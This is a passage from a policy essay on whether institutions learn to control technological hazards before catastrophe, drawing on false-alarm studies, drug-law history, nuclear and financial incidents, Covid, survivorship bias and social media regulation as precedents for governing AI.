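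The agency also looked for precautions that had proved unnecessary. For the first volume, its editors invited industry representatives to suggest examples but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner then searched the literature and interviewed experts for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume. They found 88 alleged cases, mostly in a handful of works, including one by Wildavsky.

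They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases qualified. One was the American government's response to swine flu in 1976, after an outbreak among soldiers at a base in New Jersey. The government vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the programme caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, which is close to what Collingridge recommended. But officials feared they could not distribute the stored vaccine in time.

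About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and for another third the evidence was still uncertain. In most of the others, regulators had never acted, the critics had looked at only part of the risk, or reducing one risk would have increased another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for calling many highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements.

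The result also depends heavily on the undecided cases. If all of them proved harmless, and regulators had acted on each, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33, or 38% of the list. Even the count of four is evidence only that critics of regulation complain too readily. Measuring how often regulators overreact would require a sample of regulations, chosen whether or not anyone had complained about them. The definition also leaves out rules that address a real risk at an absurd cost, which are much of what Thierer and Wildavsky object to.

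### What a list of cases can show

The failures to control leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco were serious enough to count heavily against strong optimism, regardless of how we came to hear of them. But a list of famous cases cannot show how likely institutions are to succeed, because people remember the cases that went unusually well or badly.

Choosing famous cases can greatly affect a study's conclusions. The political scientist David Vogel compared prominent regulations and concluded that Europe had been less strict than the United States but became stricter from about 1990. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) instead drew 100 risks at random from 2,878 collected from the research literature. It scored how strictly Europe and the United States regulated each risk in every year from 1970 to 2004, and found no significant difference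 on average and only a modest shift towards greater relative strictness in Europe after 1990. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) reports that only 5% of the sampled risks showed the full reversal Vogel described, and attributes the disagreement mainly to how the researchers chose their cases. Vogel could reply that a random sample gives a trivial risk the same weight as tobacco. That would justify sampling grave risks separately, but not choosing them by fame.

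Some failures are missing from every list because nobody has noticed them. Coria and colleagues report that inventories worldwide list about 350,000 chemicals and mixtures. Apart from tests that regulators require, scientists have measured fewer than 20,000 of them in the environment. Most of the rest may be harmless, but a historian can't count them as successes.

A case that looks like a success can also be judged a failure later, and this may happen to some of today's successes. A historian writing in 1935 might have listed asbestos as a success, since Britain had identified a disease and introduced rules against the dust. In about 1930 Midgley, who had put lead into petrol, helped develop CFCs as a safe replacement for the poisonous and flammable gases in refrigerators, and for more than forty years this looked like a successful adaptation.

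### What a fair test would need

For a fair test, a researcher might take every major industrial product introduced between 1900 and 1950, ask specialists to rate its danger using only what people knew when it was introduced, and follow all the dangerous ones, including those now forgotten. Other people would score the outcomes from figures on deaths, injuries and costs, without knowing which technology they were judging. That would be difficult, because most specialists would recognise asbestos from its death toll. The researcher would measure each delay in controlling a hazard from the same starting point and include the hazards that institutions still haven't controlled.

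Nobody seems to have done all of this. The sociologist Allan Mazur came closest to choosing cases before the outcome was known. He took 31 public alarms about technology from 1948 to 1971, all listed in another researcher's 1977 book, and judged a generation later whether each was valid. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he found 18 valid and 13 mistaken. Alarms were more often valid if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, while the amount of publicity made no difference. If 58% of serious alarms are valid, Thierer is wrong to treat a new alarm as probably false. But the 1977 list included only alarms that had become public controversies, Mazur knew which cases he was judging, and he did not ask how well institutions had responded.

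Hammitt and colleagues drew a fairer sample, though it too contains only risks that someone had already worried about. They also measured how strict the rules were in one place relative to another, and two governments can be equally strict while both fail to control a hazard.

The best measurements of delay come from medicine. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) looked for every medicine that any country had withdrawn for safety reasons since 1950. The median time from the first report of harm to the first withdrawal was six years, and for a quarter of the drugs it was 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. That is much shorter than the delay with asbestos, as one would expect in an industry with strong regulators and doctors who watch their patients.

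The improvement may overstate how much institutions have learned, because the data ended in 2013, when a drug launched in 2005 could not yet have shown a 15-year delay. Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent trend towards faster withdrawal among drugs launched after 1960. Doctors reported harm sooner with newer drugs, but earlier reports did not lead to quicker action. The study also leaves out harmful drugs that no country has withdrawn. Some of the withdrawals may have been mistakes, since 71% were based on reports of individual cases.

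Arizona State University's *Study charts chemicals for potential health concerns* reports that concern about a chemical in the environment typically peaks about 14 years after it first arises, and that action follows at the peak. According to its abstract, the study itself, *Epistemology of contaminants of emerging concern*, analysed 12 contaminants and dated concern by counting scientific papers. But scientists may lose interest in a chemical long before people stop being exposed to it.

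Even a perfect test might leave much doubt, because grave hazards are rare. Suppose a researcher took a fair sample of 20 and found that institutions had controlled 18 in time. The success rate would be 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If AI posed ten independent hazards of the same kind, the chance of controlling all ten in time would be between 2% and 89%.

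## Whether regulation needs a disaster, and whether the disaster can be survived

Congress passed effective rules for steamboats only after explosions, and for cars only after a widely reported scandal. If regulation usually needs a shock like these, adaptation depends partly on luck, because the shock has to be bad enough to make legislators act but not so bad that they no longer can.

### When disasters change policy

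A focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster that puts a neglected problem on the political agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls an event a potential focusing event if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals a greater danger, affects a definable place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. He uses the word "potential" because many such events change nothing.

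An event's effect depended largely on whether anyone was ready to use it. Geologists and engineers had long wanted better protection against earthquakes, so they got a hearing after each one. No comparable group of experts pressed Congress about hurricanes, and it mostly discussed relief for the victims. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed a law the next year. After nuclear accidents, supporters and opponents of nuclear power each said that events had proved them right, and the law changed little. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later encyclopedia entry, adds that focusing events work differently at different times.

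### American drug law

The US Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let companies sell medicines without testing them for safety. A bill to replace it spent five years in Congress, according to the FDA. The bill's opponents gave way after a disaster (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). In 1937 a Tennessee company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections, as a liquid, so its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, named it Elixir Sulfanilamide, and sent out 633 shipments.

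Doctors in Tulsa reported deaths that October. The FDA sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the medicine, and one of them recovered a bottle from a patient's grave. The FDA could legally seize the medicine only because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have charged the company with breaking the law. The inspectors and chemists recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. The other six or so killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. At that rate, the whole batch would have killed about 4,300 people.

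President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, less than nine months after the first reports. It required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Other dangerous medicines had not led Congress to pass such a law. Dinitrophenol, a slimming drug, had been killing and blinding people for years, as the head of the FDA pointed out. But its victims were scattered over those years, while the elixir killed more than a hundred people within weeks.

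The 1938 act later helped protect Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for nausea, and more than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe defects. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had refused to approve it because the company that wanted to sell it in the United States had not shown that it was safe. The protection was incomplete, since the company had already given samples to more than a thousand American doctors for supposed trials.

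Congress responded with the drug amendments of 1962, which made companies prove that their drugs worked. Ballentine notes that this bill, too, was already pending. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun his campaign in 1959, largely because he thought drug prices were too high. A rule about effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. The disaster therefore won votes for a bill that Kefauver had written mostly for other reasons. Peltzman, who also criticised the safety standards for cars, argued that the amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs, although that number had begun to fall before 1962.

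The FDA writes in its account of the 1938 act that this was "neither the first nor the last time" Congress passed a public health bill only after a medical disaster. The sequence still gives optimists some support, because the first disaster led to a power that limited the second, and Americans learned from the second even though most of the harm occurred in other countries. But a country can't learn this way from a disaster that reaches everyone at once.

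### Three Mile Island and the flash crash

Sometimes an industry reacts before legislators do. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The accident released little radiation and caused no confirmed deaths. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling, but nobody had clearly warned the crews in Pennsylvania.

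By the end of 1979 the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, rates them and circulates reports of faults. The political scientist Joseph Rees called these companies "hostages of each other", because another serious accident might have closed all their plants. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, though the government also tightened its rules. Even under this system, acid ate almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse before workers found the damage in 2002.

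Financial regulators responded even faster to the flash crash of 6 May 2010. American share prices fell by about 9% and then recovered most of the loss in little more than half an hour. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at extreme prices, some at a cent a share. Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule covering the shares of several hundred large companies. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it would pause for five minutes. The commission already had the legal power to do this, and exchanges had used market-wide halts since the late 1980s. But a revised version of the rule set off nearly 1,300 pauses on one day in August 2015 and may have added to the confusion.

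Both accidents frightened powerful people and did little permanent damage. That is close to ideal for learning, but it happened by chance. A slightly different sequence of errors at Three Mile Island could have released far more radiation.

### What governments learned from COVID-19

Governments don't always learn more from bigger disasters. Covid killed more than a million Americans, and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, directly or indirectly, yet governments are still not very well prepared for pandemics. Some things did improve. Scientists learned to design a vaccine within days of seeing a virus's genetic code, and many cities now test sewage for new outbreaks. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a pandemic treaty.

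But the negotiators put off the hardest question, which was how countries would share virus samples and the vaccines that companies make from them. The United States had withdrawn from the talks and left the WHO in January 2026. In August 2025 its health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology used in some of the most successful Covid vaccines. About half of American states had already weakened their health officials' emergency powers.

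Covid lacked several features of Birkland's focusing events. It lasted for years, it happened everywhere, and it had no single moment after which everyone could ask what had gone wrong. People also drew opposite lessons from it. A legislator who thought closing schools had done more harm than the virus would see weaker emergency powers as an improvement. A disaster can be so large and divisive that it leaves people less willing to prepare for the next one.

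### The civilisations without historians

Learning from a disaster also requires survivors. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People cannot manage such a risk by trial and error, because there is no second chance after the first error. Bostrom adds that institutions and attitudes formed by car crashes, epidemics and world wars may not suit this kind of danger. The point about trial and error nearly follows from the definition, but the one about institutions is less certain, because a laboratory network that spots ordinary flu early would also help against an engineered virus.

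Bostrom's argument complicates any appeal to history. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether humanity could survive technology. He wrote that the most hopeful answer was that the species "seems to have a congenital ability to come through". Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes this and agrees that people have handled such problems surprisingly well, but doubts that this would continue if a superintelligence created problems much faster. The record itself is also problematic as evidence, because any species that is still alive could say what von Neumann said.

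Suppose a thousand civilisations each face one dangerous technology. The first accident kills everyone in 500 of them, and the survivors in the other 500 pass regulations that work. Every surviving historian will report that their civilisation adapted, so the recorded success rate will be 100%, although the true rate is 50%. If the survivors then face nine more technologies with the same odds, about one of the original thousand civilisations will remain, and its historian will report ten successes out of ten.

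The size of the error depends on how many failures are fatal. Throughout the table, half of the thousand civilisations fail, but the share of those failures that leave no historian varies.

| Failures that leave no historian | Civilisations with a historian | Success rate in their records | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 100% | 50% |
| Half | 750 | 67% | 50% |
| One in ten | 950 | 53% | 50% |
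| None | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

Cars belong in the bottom row because even very bad regulation leaves plenty of people alive to record the deaths, so road deaths give a fair picture of where regulation has succeeded and failed. Nuclear weapons belong nearer the top because a full-scale war between the United States and Russia might leave few people able to record it. They don't belong in the top row, since a smaller nuclear war would leave most of humanity alive.

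### Does survival prove anything?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out a similar bias for natural disasters. Suppose that a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those and on all 500 of the others. Only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, or about 9%, will find an eruption in their past. The true risk is 5.5 times as high. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of disasters that nobody can find in their own past, because they would have left no one to look. Ćirković and his co-authors wrote mainly about asteroids and volcanoes, and thought that we could seldom learn much about man-made risks from ancient history.

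In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that survivors see unusually few disasters for any given level of risk, but he disagrees about what this implies. Survival is also evidence that the risk is low, and he shows that over a long record the two effects cancel out. He imagines a Martian who has watched Earth throughout its history. She would have been there to see it if humanity had died out, so her sample is not biased in this way, and after a long time without a fatal eruption she would rightly conclude that such eruptions are rare. A person on Earth has essentially the same evidence about eruptions and should draw the same conclusion.

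Thomas seems to be right, and his argument limits what we can conclude from the thousand civilisations. That example assumes a true rate of 50%, but a real historian has to estimate the rate. Suppose the historian starts out thinking it equally likely that dangerous technologies never destroy a civilisation and that each one has a 50% chance of doing so. Surviving a technology is twice as likely on the first view, so the historian should be 67% confident in that view after their civilisation survives one technology, and more than 99.9% confident after it survives ten.

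This helps strong optimists less than it may appear to, because humanity has met few technologies that could have destroyed it, and boilers, cars and leaded petrol were not among them. The best test is nuclear weapons, which two hostile powers have held since 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would have been about 2%, so the risk was probably lower than that. But a 1% annual risk would have left a 46% chance of avoiding war, so it is compatible with the record. Over a century, that risk would amount to a 63% chance of at least one nuclear war.

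Near misses add information that a count of wars leaves out. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches. Even if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation. Still, the safety of several countries depended for some minutes on one man's judgement.

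### Learning without a disaster

Optimists can reply that small accidents usually come first. Suppose a technology causes a hundred small accidents for every catastrophe, in random order. If a government brings it under control after ten small accidents, it has about a 91% chance of doing so before the first catastrophe. If it waits for a hundred, the chance falls to 37%. Small accidents are therefore useful mainly to institutions that learn quickly. The accidents also have to share a cause with the catastrophes. The minor incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 may help people prepare for worse mistakes of the same kind, but they would give little warning of a deliberate biological attack.

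People can also learn from near misses. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 killed few people, yet within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their governments and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The alarm of 1983 had no such effect, because it became widely known only in the 1990s. But people can instead take a near miss as proof that a system is safe. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had found damaged seals after several shuttle flights. NASA managers came to treat the damage as acceptable because each of those shuttles had returned.

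A few rules have come before any disaster. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions, including stricter ones for riskier experiments and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year and began to relax them within a few years, as evidence grew that the experiments were safer than people had feared.

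Asilomar shows that early action is possible, and its rules were easy to revise, as Collingridge recommended. It is weaker evidence that early action prevents disasters, because the danger may never have been serious. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because few laboratories could do the work, most American ones depended on government grants, and companies had little money at stake. The meeting set aside biological weapons, and the Soviet Union sent scientists to it while secretly expanding its own biological weapons programme.

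In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) also wants governments to act early on AI. He proposes trying several kinds of regulation at once and giving extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits. He does not expect companies to do enough on their own. He treats Covid as a warning of what happens when governments ignore rare disasters, and public health as one model for how to prepare. Some American states have passed AI laws without waiting for a catastrophe. But if Covid did so little to improve preparation for pandemics, a forecast about AI will probably persuade fewer governments than Kolt hopes.

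### An AI accident of the right size

An AI accident would be most likely to change policy if it happened suddenly, hurt identifiable people and had a cause that investigators could prove. People could recover from it if they could stop the system quickly and the damage stayed in one place. Suppose that an AI agent managing an electricity network cuts off one region for four days in winter, and 200 people die. Records show which model gave the commands, the company switches it off, and engineers restore the supply. That is about twice as many people as the elixir killed, and the cause is just as clear. If legislators were already considering a bill on testing such systems, the accident might well lead them to pass it. Without such a bill, they might ban AI from electricity networks but leave the same model in charge of water supplies.

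Many of the harms people fear from AI would not produce a public disaster that could prompt regulation. If AI slowly pushed people out of work, there would be no single event to react to. A failure in a military system might be kept secret, as the 1983 alarm was. An attack using an open-weight model would shock the public, but nobody could recall the copies the way the FDA's inspectors recalled the elixir. Nielsen thinks the dispute over whether superintelligence threatens humanity may be hard to settle without an actual catastrophe. If he is right, a government that waits for agreement about that danger may not get it until a catastrophe happens, when it would be too late to learn from it.

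The amount of harm it takes to make governments act also varies enormously. A little over a hundred deaths led to a change in American drug law in 1938, while more than a million American deaths from Covid brought few lasting safeguards. For engineered pandemics, the range between too small to prompt action and too large to recover from may be very narrow. An outbreak severe enough to prompt stronger safeguards than Covid did might leave no government able to adopt them.

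## Social media as a test of adaptation to digital technology

Most hazards that institutions have controlled, or failed to control, were physical products. Social media is a closer precedent for AI because it is software, it spread around the world within a few years, and it already runs on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the algorithms that choose what each user sees "are a kind of AI". Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006 and had a billion users by 2012. TikTok, which relies even more on recommendations, reached a billion users about four years after its international launch.

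Narayanan and Kapoor treat social media as the exception to their hopeful account of driverless cars. They say market forces arguably failed to make the companies' revenue depend on what was good for society, and that TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations. They concede that regulators "have been slow to act", and offer two explanations. One is that people can usually trace a car crash to its cause, while harm from social media is extremely hard to attribute and the research is still disputed. The other is that people have had over a century to develop standards for safe transport, and didn't hold manufacturers responsible for safety in the early decades of the car.

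The point about standards is true but not very reassuring, since every new technology starts without them. The attribution problem matters more, because it could recur with many uses of AI.

### Why harm from a feed is hard to trace

A depressed teenager who spends five hours a day on Instagram may be depressed because of Instagram. Or she may use it so much because she is depressed, or trouble at home may explain both. Nearly everyone she knows uses it too, so researchers struggle to find similar teenagers who don't. No two feeds are the same, and the companies keep changing them and hold most of the data.

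Even users who know that a platform makes them unhappy may not leave. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for four weeks. On average, the students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok while others stayed, but would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their college leave together. Thierer expects users to learn from experience and change their habits, but these students had little to gain by changing theirs alone.

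### What experiments on feeds have found

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by changing people's feeds at random. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on the largest such experiments around the 2020 American election. In one, which included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political knowledge and hostility to the other party did not measurably change. In another, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the posts from like-minded sources seen by about 23,000 Facebook users by around a third, again with no measurable effect on their attitudes.

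The results, published in 2023, are good evidence that changing a feed for three months has little effect on adults' politics, but weaker evidence that feeds are harmless. Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so users who kept the algorithm may have seen unusually little misinformation in their feeds. The academics controlled what they published, but Meta ran the experiments and held the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's invited observer, called this "independence by permission".

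Later researchers worked without the platform's permission. In a study published in *Science* in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts on X expressing hostility to political opponents or to democracy. The extension moved those posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 campaign. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared this to roughly three years of ordinary change in American attitudes, but nobody knows whether the effect would last.

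In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

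This may help explain the null results of 2020, since Meta's users had been exposed to its algorithms for years before anyone switched them off. X and Facebook differ in many ways, so this explanation is only a guess. But if it is right, a law that lets users turn off recommendations may not undo the effects they have already had.

### The dispute over teenagers

Some of the best evidence that social media harms young people comes from Facebook's gradual expansion across American colleges between 2004 and 2006. Because colleges gained access at different times, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students whose college had just joined with students who were still waiting. In their 2022 paper, they found that Facebook worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average), about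 a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The students were older than the children whom governments now want to protect, and most of the effect came before Facebook had a personalised feed. The researchers attributed the harm to students comparing themselves unfavourably with other students, which a ban on recommendation algorithms would not prevent.

By contrast, a University of Manchester study followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years and found no evidence that heavier use of social media led to more anxiety or depression a year later. Following the same children over time is much better than surveying them once, but the pupils estimated their own use, and the study could have missed harm that came and went within a year. It also compared heavy users with light users, and both groups were growing up among friends who were online. If social media harms teenagers by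 changing how all of them spend their time, light users may suffer too, and the comparison would miss this shared harm.

Even a small average effect can matter when almost everyone is exposed. In a hypothetical population of 20 million teenagers, 10% are seriously depressed. If depression scores follow a bell curve and everyone's score worsens by 0.085 standard deviations, the share rises to about 11.6%. That is some 300,000 more teenagers, though no parent or doctor could tell which ones they were.

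### Legislators and regulators

For most of this period, American law made it difficult to sue social media companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally protects online companies from liability for what their users post. Congress wrote it before recommendation feeds existed, and courts interpreted it broadly. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

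State officials had acted much earlier. In 2008 MySpace and then Facebook reached agreements with the attorneys general of 49 states to make their sites safer and look for ways to check users' ages. The officials were mainly worried about adults who used the sites to find and abuse children. That was a real danger, but the agreements did little about compulsive use, and age checks were still weak in 2026.

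The European Union's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. It requires them to assess the risks they create and to offer at least one feed that isn't based on a profile of the user. The European Commission imposed the first fine in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue check marks, keeping a poor archive of advertisements and denying researchers data. In February 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and recommendations broke the law by encouraging addiction. That case addressed the main complaint about feeds, but the finding came two and a half years after the law began to apply and, because it is preliminary, does not oblige TikTok to change anything.

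Australia went further in December 2025 by requiring the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, published its first results in July. According to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March. The share using social media, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children who had accounts before the rule still had them or had opened new ones. The regulator blamed weak age checks and was investigating five platforms.

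A smaller study by the University of Newcastle, which followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, had similar results. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents reported using a fake account. Only about two thirds had encountered an age check, and the most common kinds required them to state their age or provide a photo.

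The Australian government defended the rule by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison has some merit. Many American teenagers kept drinking after states raised the age to 21, but fewer young people died in car crashes. A widely broken rule can therefore still reduce harm. However, eSafety's first figures cover only changes in use.

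Schools could act more easily. France banned phones in schools for pupils up to about 15 in 2018, and by the end of 2025 more than half of American states had restricted them. The evidence on these bans is mixed. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools and found that those at schools with strict rules had no better mental wellbeing than those at schools with looser ones. David Figlio and Umut Özek found that in one large Florida district, suspensions increased in the first year of a ban and test scores rose slightly in the second. A phone ban may be worth having because it helps pupils concentrate, even if it doesn't improve their mental health.

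### American juries and a $17 billion settlement

The biggest change in the United States came through the courts. Lawyers avoided Section 230 by suing over the platforms' design instead of the posts on them. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict there, which MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) describes as a finding that the companies designed their services to be addictive. Meta appealed in July. In August the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treating young people, according to the Associated Press's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

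Jurors decide whether a product probably contributed to one plaintiff's illness, and they can consider her history and the company's internal documents, as juries did with tobacco. Their verdict doesn't tell us the average effect on millions of teenagers that researchers want to measure. The courts could act without knowing that effect. This helps when scientists disagree, but it is dangerous if the jurors are mistaken.

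Meta settled the largest case on 26 August, eight days into a trial. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out what it promised for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- no counts of likes and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
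- the option of a feed that isn't personalised
- an independent auditor who can take concerns to the attorneys general

The Minnesota Attorney General (2026) says Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if its competitors accept similar terms. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) calls this the largest state consumer-protection settlement apart from those with tobacco companies in the 1990s. But it is small relative to Meta's revenue, which Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, put at $201 billion for 2025. Meta will pay over ten years, so even the maximum is less than 1% of that revenue per year. The limits on teenagers' use may cost Meta more than the payments do.

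The settlement also tries to stop competitors from undercutting one another. If Meta alone cut teenagers off after an hour, many would open TikTok. So the settlement lowers the limit from two hours to one, and lengthens the night block, only if the other platforms agree to similar terms. This is a sensible answer to the race that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, objects to the method, because the states earn up to $5 billion more by persuading Meta's competitors to accept its terms. She found no precedent for a company paying officials in this way. TikTok then agreed to pay Alabama $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it.

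Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some critics think the states obtained promises from Meta that would have been unconstitutional as laws. Courts have blocked several state laws on children's use of social media because the laws restricted speech. A settlement avoids that obstacle, but it also avoids a public debate in a legislature and, in this case, a verdict.

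Private settlement terms can also favour the company. More than 1,600 school districts filed complaints against the platforms in 2026, and one of them, Breathitt County in Kentucky, settled in May before its trial. Boninger (2026) found in *Taken for a Googley Ride* that the district's agreement with Google entrenched Google's products in its schools and released the company from responsibility for possible future harms. Hundreds of other districts might copy the agreement. In Los Angeles, Meta and Snap settled during jury selection for the second test trial, so that case produced no verdict either (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

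### Twenty years of failure, or adaptation under way?

Whether institutions acted in time depends on when the count starts. The Meta settlement came 20 years after News Feed launched, five years after newspapers reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenage girls, and four years after the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges, which provided some of the first good evidence of cause and effect. Experts still don't broadly agree about the harm, so if the count starts when they do, governments have acted early.

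Nobody can yet say whether the response is sufficient. Australia has measured a small drop in use, the settlement's limits are new, and Europe's main case on addictive design has reached only a preliminary finding. The burdens of the response are just as uncertain. Age checks can require adults as well as children to provide a photo or an identity document, and a lonely teenager may lose her only friends. These burdens have to be weighed against any illnesses that earlier limits would have prevented.

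The case for calling this a failure is that the usual defences didn't work for most of two decades. Users couldn't easily leave while others stayed, competition rewarded the most absorbing feed, and Section 230 kept most injured people out of court. Congress didn't replace Section 230 or require companies to share their data. Someone who was 13 when Facebook reached a billion users was 27 when Meta settled, so any protection for teenagers came too late for that generation.

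An optimist can answer that adaptation normally looks like this when people have good reason to be unsure. Officials in 2008 acted quickly but mostly targeted a different danger, so strict laws then might have missed the problem too. Once better evidence appeared, schools, states, juries and foreign governments responded within a few years, without waiting for Congress. Norms also changed. Law360's *Jury Picked For Meta Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that no prospective juror in Meta's August trial would say that Facebook or Instagram was safe for children. This is fairly quick compared with the response to cars, where 42 years passed between a national safety conference and an effective federal law.

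Critics also can't count the years of inaction as evidence that institutions failed to adapt without first showing that social media does substantial harm. If it does little harm to most teenagers, then legislators who did nothing were right, even if only by luck, and the strict rules of 2025 and 2026 may be a mistake.

But studies of the average American user do not measure the harm in other countries, where it was sometimes greater. In 2018 the head of a United Nations inquiry said that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, where the army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya Muslims from their homes. Facebook admitted that year that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

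Governments also failed to find out how harmful social media was, which would have been easier than deciding how strictly to regulate it. They could have required the platforms to give independent researchers data, or to test new features on a random group of users and publish the results. That would have cost little and restricted nobody's speech, and it would have been worth doing whether the harm was large or trivial. In terms of the stages of delay, governments had noticed a possible harm but did little to help experts agree about it. This weakens the optimist's best defence, that the evidence was unclear, because institutions were partly to blame for that.

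### What would settle the argument

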